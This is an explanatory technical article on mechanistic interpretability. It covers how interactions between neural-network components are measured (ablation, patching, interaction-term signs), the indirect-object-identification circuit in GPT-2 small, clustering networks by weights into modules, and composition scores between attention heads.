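# Predicting which parts of a neural network interact: modules, causal graphs, and tests for redundancy and synergy

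## Components, circuits and causal graphs

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers in those steps until the outputs are good enough, but nobody specifies which part of the network should do what. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out afterwards by dividing the trained network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. This is easiest when the parts work separately. When two parts depend on each other, removing one and measuring the effect can mislead researchers about both. A network with a thousand parts has about half a million pairs that could depend on each other in this way.

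The network's wiring may narrow the search for interacting parts. If the network's graph divides into modules, which are groups of parts more strongly linked to each other than to the rest, then most interactions are probably within modules, and researchers could study each module more or less on its own. Whether this works depends on the kind of link, since weights, activity and function can each suggest a different grouping. It also depends on what counts as an interaction, which researchers measure with two opposite signs.

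### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes on a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect its weights without running it, so a grouping based on weights is a prediction made before measuring any activations. Any measurement of activations is specific to the data used.

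Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a residual stream, a shared channel that does no processing itself. The stream is the running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds its result back.

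Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers both add to the residual stream. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix acts on the stream at the current position, and the key matrix acts on the stream at that position and all earlier ones. The head attends strongly to positions where the two results match well. The value matrix determines what the head reads from those positions, and the output matrix determines the direction in which it writes this into the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing the stream through a bank of neurons with a nonlinear activation function.

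Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's output. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual textbook formulation, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, is equivalent to running each head separately with its own block of the matrix and summing the outputs. Each head also works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or even tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and not interact. The stream's capacity is still limited, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them have to pass information through it.

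### From a forward pass to a graph

In a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, each component's input is a sum with one term from each earlier component. Each term gives an edge. For example, head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) contributes a term to the input of head 8.6, so an edge runs from 3.0 to 8.6. Together, the edges form a directed graph without cycles, with the token vectors at one end and the logits, the scores for each possible next token, at the other. The graph is causal because an edge from one component to another means that changing the first can directly change the second.

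*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The counts are this large partly because each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value. Nearly every component connects to nearly every later one, so knowing that an edge exists is almost useless without knowing how strong it is.

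A circuit is a subgraph that carries out a particular behaviour. To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it, run what remains, and compare the result with that of the full network. The choice of nodes limits how good a circuit can be, and neurons, heads and layers are only the most convenient choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks do not naturally decompose into these units, because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Some methods therefore use learned features or pieces of weight matrices as nodes. A "component" is any part of a network that one treats as a unit, including all of these kinds of node.

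### Ablation, noising and denoising

Ablation disables a component by replacing its output. The crudest version replaces it with zeros, which also removes the output's average value. Later components may rely on that average as a fixed offset. Mean ablation keeps it by replacing the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, so only the variation between inputs is lost.

Activation patching instead replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value, and observes how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The experimenter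 repeats this for every component of interest. The test detects only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. It will miss a component that registers that the text is in English or that it is about a landmark's location, because both prompts share these features.

Patching can be done by noising or denoising. Noising corrupts one part of a clean run to test whether that part is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising restores one part of a corrupted run to test whether that part is sufficient to recover the behaviour. The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that becomes active only if A and B both deliver their signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, noising A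 alone has no effect, because B still works, but denoising either one restores the output.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this asymmetry to label edges. They extracted one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. ADDER edges carry signals that sum. To check the labels on GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing a second AND edge made little further difference, removing a single OR edge did almost nothing, and removing a second ADDER edge added considerably to the effect of the first. If one circuit is much larger than the other, some ADDER edges are mislabelled, so the experiments use circuits with equal numbers of edges.

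### The interaction term and its sign

Let v be a measure of task performance, and let everything except two components stay in place. The interaction term for the pair is

v(both present) − v(only first) − v(only second) + v(neither).

The interaction between two components is zero when their effects add. It is positive when they are synergistic, meaning that together they supply what neither supplies alone, and negative when they are redundant, meaning that either can supply what the other does. The toy units that Chen and colleagues built for their three gates illustrate these cases. Two heads send constant signals to a unit, whose input x is the sum of the signals. When both signals are 1, the unit ReLU(x − 1) behaves as an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as an OR gate, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. For the addition gate, the signals are 1 and 1.5 and the unit is ReLU(x).

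| Gate | Both | Only first | Only second | Neither | Interaction term | Joint damage minus summed single damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **+1** | 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **−1** | 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 |
| Addition | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | **0** | 2.5 − (1 + 1.5) = 0 |

The interaction term can be calculated from two patching effects. Noising the first component in a clean run lowers v by v(both) − v(only second). Denoising it in a run where both components are corrupted raises v by v(only first) − v(neither). The decrease minus the increase is exactly the interaction term, provided that nothing else differs between the two runs. Cooperative game theory uses the same idea, defining an interaction as the change in one player's marginal contribution when another player is present (*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*,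 2024).

Game theorists also let the background vary. *Faith-Shap* (2022), a paper on attributing predictions to groups of features, defines the four-term difference relative to a set of other features that are already present. The difference can change with that set, and the Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of it over all such sets. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on faster ways to compute the index, treats a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, as in the table.

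Instead of calculating the interaction term directly, experimenters often ablate each component alone, ablate both together, and subtract the sum of the single damages from the joint damage. The last column of the table shows this difference, which is always the interaction term with its sign reversed. The joint damage is v(both) − v(neither), and the single damages are v(both) − v(only second) and v(both) − v(only first). Subtracting both single damages from the joint damage gives v(only first) + v(only second) − v(both) − v(neither), which is the negative of the interaction term.

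The labels "synergy" and "redundancy" cause confusion. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablates attention heads and a set of MLP components separately and together, and uses "synergy" for a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. Its one clear result, which it describes as a single unreplicated measurement, is that the joint effect in the model AlphaMed-8B fell 1.806 short of the expected 7.628. It interprets this shortfall as redundancy. If those effects are losses of performance, however, the interaction term is +1.806, and the pattern resembles an AND gate, because the first removal left less for the second to destroy. The two losses do overlap, but losses also overlap this way along a chain, where every link is necessary and none can replace another. Figures that use joint minus summed damage need their sign changed before being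 compared with interaction terms.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most closely studied circuit with interacting parts, which performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong one's, averages 3.56 and serves as v in much of the research on the circuit.

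Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour backwards from the logits using path patching, which sends an altered value only along chosen paths to show one component's direct effect on another. They found 26 heads in seven roles.

| Role | Heads | Attends from and to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to the first "John" | records at "went" that "John" came just before |
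| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" to the first | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" to "went" | gives the same signal by way of the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" to the second "John" | alters the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" to "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
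| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies; four resemble name movers | takes over when the name movers are gone |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" to "Mary" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. These heads pass on the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect on the logit difference.

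When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads had taken over the copying. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which presents a method for finding backup components, measures it in its own set-up. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups lowers it by 1.30, which is more than the 0.67 total from removing the eleven heads one at a time and so shows that the heads are redundant.

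Redundancy also makes it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. The 26 heads on their own reach 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads does at least as well by that measure. Its weakness appears only when one removes further heads from both the circuit and the full model, and the full model then performs much better. Even the 26-head circuit fails the hardest version of this test. A search for the set of heads whose removal most separates the circuit from the model found one that left their logit differences 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

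The sign of the interaction term can be read as synergy or redundancy only if both components help, and the negative name-movers do harm. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which examines interactions hidden in patching results, found that they do this harm largely when the S-inhibition heads are working. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the harm from each negative name-mover falls by half. In the four-term formula, harm that depends on another component gives a negative value, the same sign as redundancy, although neither head could stand in for the other.

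### What the wiring might reveal in advance

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model with a single attention layer, two heads, no MLPs and no normalisation on a symbolic version of IOI, and it solved the task perfectly. One head roughly promotes both names, the other promotes the right name and suppresses the wrong one, and the logits are the sum of the two heads' contributions. In this architecture neither head can affect the other, so their interaction term for the logit difference must be zero whatever the weights are. The interaction term for probabilities can be nonzero, because converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

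GPT-2 small offers no such guarantee. Its heads feed one another across layers, and MLPs and normalisation steps sit in between. There are still regularities. In the circuits that Chen and colleagues recovered for IOI, AND gates mostly join heads with different roles, and OR gates almost always join heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. They describe this from drawings of the circuits for a single task, which makes it suggestive at best. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* points the same way for heads in sequence: all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head behaved like AND gates, each head losing effect once the other was gone. (The paper reports these as negative numbers, under the reverse sign.)

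The interaction between duplicate-token and induction heads is harder to predict. Chen and colleagues found edges from duplicate-token heads to induction heads as part of an AND gate, which suggests synergy. But both groups also send the S-inhibition heads the position where the repeated name first appeared, which suggests redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scored synergy and redundancy separately for all 45 pairs among ten IOI heads. This pairing was the most redundant, at 0.226, with no synergy. The strongest synergy, 0.383, was between induction and S-inhibition heads. An edge joins the heads in both cases, so the edge alone could not have predicted whether a pair would be synergistic or redundant. Could the weights along those edges, or how the edges group into modules, have predicted which pairs would interact, and with which sign?

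## Finding modules by clustering a network's weights

A simple way to look for modules is to treat the network as a graph, set the strength of each connection to the magnitude of its weight, and group the neurons with a clustering algorithm. These groups are structural modules, because they are based on connections alone. Researchers hope that they are also functional modules, each doing its own part of the task, but neither kind guarantees the other. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a study of networks trained by reinforcement learning, distinguishes the two. Sun and Guyon (2023) point out in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that no definition of modularity is accepted in every field.

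### Building the graph and scoring a division

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for image classifiers. In a multilayer perceptron, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the output logits. An edge connects each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The edges have no direction or sign, and the graph leaves out biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs). In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, the nodes are channels, and each edge's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter that links two channels.

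Filan and colleagues score a division into k modules by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over modules of (weight of edges leaving the module ÷ volume of the module)

A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a module's volume is the total degree of its neurons. A low n-cut means that little weight crosses the boundaries between modules. Suppose you pick a module at random, then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The chance that the edge leads out of the module is the n-cut divided by k, the number of modules.

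Another common score is Newman–Girvan modularity, written Q:

Q = sum over modules of [weight inside the module ÷ total weight − (volume of the module ÷ total volume)²]

The squared term is the share of weight that would fall inside the module if edges joined neurons at random in proportion to their degrees. Without it, putting every neuron into a single module would always score best. Maximising Q also determines the number of modules, k, which has to be chosen in advance for the n-cut.

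Suppose a network has four inputs and four hidden units, split into two groups with two inputs and two hidden units each. Weights are 1 within a group and 0.1 between groups. The eight edges within groups have a total weight of 8, and the eight between groups have a total weight of 0.8. Every neuron has degree 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2, so each group of four neurons has a volume of 4 × 2.2 = 8.8.

n-cut = 0.8/8.8 + 0.8/8.8 ≈ 0.18

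Q = 8/8.8 − (0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.41

An edge end in either group leads out of it about 9% of the time. (Some definitions halve the n-cut, which would make it 0.09.)

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. The algorithm divides each neuron's edge weights by its degree and subtracts the resulting matrix from the identity matrix. It then takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses each neuron's k entries in them as its coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it can't distinguish the groups. The second separates them because it is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Its eigenvalue is 1 − 1.8/2.2 ≈ 0.18, the same as the n-cut.

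A good score does not by itself show that training has produced modules. Suppose a network has four layers of equal width and all its weights are the same. If the first two layers form one module and the last two form another, two thirds of the weight is inside modules, compared with an expected half. Q is then about 0.17, even though the network has no structure beyond its layers. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with a null model. They randomly shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and cluster the result in the same way, repeating this 50 times. The shuffled networks have the same layers and the same set of weights in each layer, so any difference in n-cut comes from where training put those weights.

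### Trained networks against their shuffles

Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and clustered each into 12 modules. They then pruned the networks, removing weights during further training until 90% were gone, and clustered them again. They also tried three common ways to limit overfitting. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, and L2 regularisation penalises their squares. They repeated the experiments with small convolutional networks and with VGG, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs.

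The table shows how many networks out of five had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles, before and after pruning.

| Network and data | No regularisation | Dropout | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
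| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Perceptrons trained without a weight penalty always had a lower n-cut than their shuffles, but convolutional networks mostly did not. L1 regularisation strongly reversed the result for perceptrons. Pruned MNIST perceptrons had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. The L2 results for perceptrons need some caution, because a few of these networks had an n-cut near zero after small groups of neurons became almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained such networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

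They also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. All six had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but some margins were tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185.

A network can be more modular than its shuffled versions without being very modular. The unregularised MNIST perceptrons had an average n-cut of 10.02 before pruning and 8.88 after it. Dividing by 12, the number of modules, shows that on average about 84% of the connection weight at a module's neurons led to other modules before pruning, and 74% after. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

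The number of modules matters too. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned perceptrons into 4, 7 or 10 modules, at least seven out of ten networks in every condition scored better than all 320 of their shuffled versions. With two modules, none did, probably because the algorithm was cutting the networks between two layers, and shuffling the weights within each layer hardly affects the score of such a cut.

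Networks seem to become clusterable by learning something, even something useless. Perceptrons trained on 60,000 random images with random labels could not learn the labels, and none was more clusterable than versions of itself with shuffled weights. When Filan and colleagues used only 3,000 random images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

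Filan and colleagues suspected that modules form when parts of a network can work independently, so they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one task, the label was the sum of the digits modulo 10, which a network could compute by processing each half separately and then combining the results. Every network trained on this task was more clusterable than its shuffled versions. When both halves showed the same digit and the label was that digit, only two or three out of five networks were. Filan and colleagues also expected networks trained on a mixture of MNIST and pictures of vertical lines to be more clusterable than networks trained on either alone, but their n-cuts fell between those of the other two groups.

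### Rescaling a neuron changes the graph

A more basic problem with the procedure is that a network's graph can change while the function it computes stays the same. A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged, so multiplying its incoming weights and its bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels this exactly.

If the example network has two outputs, one per group, again with weights of 1 within groups and 0.1 between them, its n-cut and Q are still 0.18 and 0.41. Rescaling a single hidden unit by a factor of 10 in this way raises the n-cut to 0.25 and lowers Q to 0.27 for the same division into groups.

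Rescaling can move a neuron from one module to another. Suppose a neuron gets most of its input from one group and sends most of its output to the other. It will cluster with the first group if its incoming weights are large, and with the second if its outgoing weights are large.

Filan and colleagues dealt with this problem when they added a training penalty to make networks more clusterable. Training could have lowered the penalty just by rescaling neurons, so after every step they rescaled each hidden neuron to give its incoming weights and bias a norm of √2. This rule makes scores comparable, but it is a convention, and fixing the norm of the outgoing weights instead would produce a different graph. Comparing a network with its shuffles does not solve the problem either, because shuffling preserves the overall scale of each layer but not the scale of each neuron. A trained network may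 therefore differ from its shuffles partly because of how its neurons are scaled.

### Do weight clusters have functions?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the clusters have specific functions. They clustered image classifiers into 16 modules, or 32 for ImageNet networks. They then split each module into groups by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group was important if removing its neurons hurt performance, and coherent if its neurons tended to respond to the same input features.

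The groups were important more often than expected by chance, but the average group was not always more important than a random one. The groups were reliably more coherent than random ones, though only for features other than the class label. This is modest evidence that weight clusters have functions, and weaker evidence that their neurons interact, because removing a whole group measures only the joint damage. Removing the neurons one at a time might have done just as much damage in total.

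Other researchers have tried to make networks form modules during training, instead of only looking for them afterwards. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* penalises long connections during training and then looks for modules in the trained network. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) argues that penalties which push weights into preset groups reduce accuracy and fail to give the groups meaningful roles. Its alternative makes modules compete, so that each input uses only a few and different inputs use different ones.

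Filan and colleagues' own results partly support the complaint about accuracy. In small pruned networks, their penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but it also lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. Initializing perceptrons with clustered weights did not reduce accuracy, however, and it lowered the n-cut of pruned MNIST networks from 8.88 to 5.75. The complaint about roles is harder to answer, because a lower n-cut shows only that the weights are more clearly separated into clusters.

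### Clustering by what units respond to and what they affect

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, clustered units by function rather than by weights. They trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, using dropout, L1 or L2 regularisation at various strengths. They kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They calculated a similarity for every pair of units in a layer, then searched for the division of units with the highest Q, using similarities in place of weights.

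People can disagree about what makes two units similar, so they used four measures, each with and without normalisation. The two "upstream" measures, which concern what drives the units, are the covariance of their activations across images and whether the same small changes to the pixels affect both units. The two "downstream" measures concern how the units affect the rest of the network. One is whether changes in the two units affect the same outputs. The other is the mixed second derivative of the loss, which shows how much the effect of changing one unit depends on the other.

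For small changes in two activations, the interaction term, a four-term difference, is approximately the mixed derivative multiplied by both changes. Lange and colleagues used the derivative's absolute value, so their clusters group interacting units whether the interaction is synergistic or redundant.

The upstream measures largely agreed with each other about which units belong together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Training did not create this gap, which was slightly larger in 500 untrained networks. Units that respond to the same things therefore don't necessarily interact, at least in these small networks.

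Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can supply the information when dropout removes another. Lange and colleagues suggest that this duplication may also be why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If they are right, a high score can be a sign of duplication rather than a division of labour.

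### Finding the weights that a subtask needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that clustering units may not reveal functions, because the weights do the computing and a unit can do little more than carry signals for several computations. They freeze a trained network's weights and train a mask that removes as many weights as possible while the network still performs a chosen subtask. The remaining weights are the module for that subtask. Inverting the mask removes only those weights, which shows what the network can do without them.

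In one experiment, the network had to add two pairs of two-digit numbers separately, modulo 100. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. An efficient network could learn addition once and use it for both pairs. To make this possible, Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network only one pair at a time.

| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
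| Feedforward | those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | all except those for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all except those for the first sum | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. Both networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. In another experiment, the network had to add or multiply, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The modules for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether operations share weights depends more on whether they use the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the operations are.

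This is encouraging for finding separate modules from a network's connections, and it fits the result for images made of two digits. Csordás and colleagues call it redundant to learn the same function again, which is true in the everyday sense, but the word can easily mislead. When they removed the weights for the first sum, the other adder did not compute that sum instead. Two modules can perform the same operation and still be unable to replace each other, because each receives only its own inputs.

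Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, used a similar method on a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last items. They masked activations instead of weights, using mean ablation. The circuits kept from 13% of the activations (for copying) to 39% (for putting a second string before the first).

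The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting (moving the first item to the end) overlapped more than most. For any two of them, 36% to 42% of the activations in at least one circuit were in both, compared with 20% to 30% for most pairs of circuits. Each of the three keeps 16% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 9%. Some of the overlap beyond chance may come from layers that most circuits keep or drop. Sharing activations is evidently not enough to share a function, since the reversing circuit solved only 1% of the swapping examples, and the shifting circuit solved none of the reversing or swapping examples.

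Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every activation that appeared in either one. On a task called echo, which repeats only the last item of a string, the circuit for repeating a string solved 6% of examples and the reversing circuit solved none. The combined circuit solved 78%, but its accuracy on reversing was only 10%, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone. The echo result is not a clean measure of synergy, because the two circuits share many activations and were tested with different replacement values. The combined circuit replaces the activations it leaves out with averages from the repeating task, while the reversing circuit uses averages from the reversing task.

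### What a clustering predicts about interactions

Two neurons in the same layer have no edge between them. A weight clustering puts them in the same module because both connect strongly to the same neighbours. Their signals therefore often meet in the same later neurons, and signals that meet in a nonlinear unit can interact. A weight clustering thus predicts larger interaction terms, of either sign, for pairs within a module than for pairs in different modules. If no weights cross between two modules and their contributions to the logits add up, the interaction term for the logits is exactly zero, as it was for the two heads in Adhikari's model. The modules in the MNIST perceptrons are far from this separate, since roughly three quarters of a typical module's edge ends lead out of it even after pruning.

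The clustering cannot predict whether an interaction will be synergy or redundancy. In the toy gates of Chen and colleagues, the AND unit has two incoming weights of +1 and a bias of −1, the OR unit has two incoming weights of −1 and a bias of +1, and the addition unit has two incoming weights of +1 and no bias. Their interaction terms differ, but all three have the same incoming edges in a graph of absolute weights without biases.

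Keeping the signs of the weights preserves some of this information. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) trained recurrent networks to pick the stronger of two noisy signals, with each neuron able only to excite or only to inhibit others. The neurons formed two groups that favoured different choices, with mainly excitatory connections within each group and mainly inhibitory connections between them. A score that takes signs into account identifies these groups as two modules. With absolute weights, strong inhibition counts as a strong connection, so the two groups could end up in one module.

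Even signed weights would not show which neurons are active on a given input. A large weight has no effect when its neuron is inactive, and two neurons in the same module may never be active together. Grouping components that are used together requires running the network on data.

In the networks that Filan and colleagues clustered, weights directly link one layer's neurons or channels to the next layer's. Transformers raise a further difficulty because their attention heads communicate through the residual stream, and no single weight matrix links a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 8. Before clustering the heads, researchers have to calculate the strength of the edge between two heads from the matrix that one uses to write to the stream and the matrices that the other uses to read from it.

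## Predicting communication from products of weight matrices

An earlier head uses one matrix to write to the residual stream, and a later head uses others to read from it. Multiplying the write matrix by one of the read matrices gives the effective direct connection between the two heads, known as a virtual weight. Virtual weights can serve as the edges of a graph, but it is hard to tell which of them the model uses.

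### Three kinds of composition

A head's four matrices are multiplied in pairs. The value and output matrices give the OV matrix, which converts the stream at an attended position into what the head writes. The query and key matrices give the QK matrix, which determines how well two positions match. In GPT-2 small the stream has 768 dimensions, so both products are 768 × 768. But the head has only 64 dimensions, so each product has rank at most 64, and the head can write to at most 64 independent directions.

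Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, depending on which of the later head's matrices takes the earlier head's output as input. The IOI circuit contains all three.

| Composition | Where the earlier head writes | What it changes in the later head | Reading matrix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | the current position | what it looks for | QK, transposed | S-inhibition to name-mover |
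| Key | the position it may attend to | which positions match | QK | previous-token to induction |
| Value | the position it attends to | what it copies | OV | duplicate-token to S-inhibition |

The matching step can itself make two earlier heads interact. If x is the stream at the current position and y is the stream at an earlier one, their match is xᵀ·QK·y, before the softmax function turns matches into attention. Suppose one head adds a vector a to x and another adds a vector b to y. Leaving out normalisation, the interaction term for the match is

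(x + a)ᵀ·QK·(y + b) − (x + a)ᵀ·QK·y − xᵀ·QK·(y + b) + xᵀ·QK·y = aᵀ·QK·b.

Two heads therefore interact when one writes to the query side of a match, the other writes to the key side, and the QK matrix links what they write. The sign of the interaction depends on a and b, which vary with the input. If both heads write to the query side, their interaction term for the match is zero, although the softmax can introduce an interaction afterwards.

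### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a score for how strongly two heads are connected:

composition score = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the earlier head's OV matrix and R is the later head's reading matrix from the table. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

The simplest case is a writer with a single output direction u and a reader with a single input direction r, both of length 1. The score is then the absolute value of r·u, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions are aligned and 0 if they are orthogonal, in which case the reader receives nothing from the writer. If the directions are random, the squared cosine averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and each has the same average.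 A typical chance score is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

The chance level is the same for matrices of higher rank, since the squared score still averages exactly 1/d when the writer's output is rotated at random. But the highest score two heads can realistically reach is well below 1. Two heads that use exactly the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, score only 1/√64 = 0.125.

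The score can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy. It also ignores the normalisation that a model applies to the stream before each layer. Elhage and colleagues argue that this problem is minor, because one can merge normalisation into the adjacent weights up to a variable scaling.

In very small models, the plain score is informative. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked key composition while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. The heads that became induction heads lost key composition with other first-layer heads, but not with the previous-token heads that feed them.

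### Splitting heads into channels

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that the IOI research had already shown to communicate. The plain score was not reliably higher for these pairs than for a random head.

To fix this, they used the singular value decomposition to write each head's OV or QK matrix as a sum of 64 rank-one components. Each component reads one direction, writes one direction and has its own strength. The components are numbered from zero in order of decreasing strength, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest component of head 8.6. One can then calculate the composition score for a single component instead of a whole head.

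An example shows why this helps. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions of equal strength. They are either oriented at random, or they share exactly one direction and are otherwise random.

| Comparison | No shared direction | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole writer with whole reader | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| One component of the writer with whole reader | 0.036 | 0.125 for the shared component |

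A single shared direction hardly changes the score for the whole heads. This small difference is easy to miss because real heads aren't oriented at random, so their scores vary for many other reasons. But the shared component alone scores more than three times the chance level.

Merullo and colleagues found this pattern for query composition. Component 8.6.2 of an S-inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average component of its head when paired with name-mover head 9.9. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component. For value composition, duplicate-token head 3.0 communicated with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two of its components.

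To check that the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted single components from the weights and measured how much more name-mover 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring component of one S-inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though for head 7.3 it had little effect. The average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the highest-scoring component of each S-inhibition head. It fell to 0.04 when they instead kept only each head's strongest component, so name-mover 9.9 evidently does not read what these heads write most strongly.

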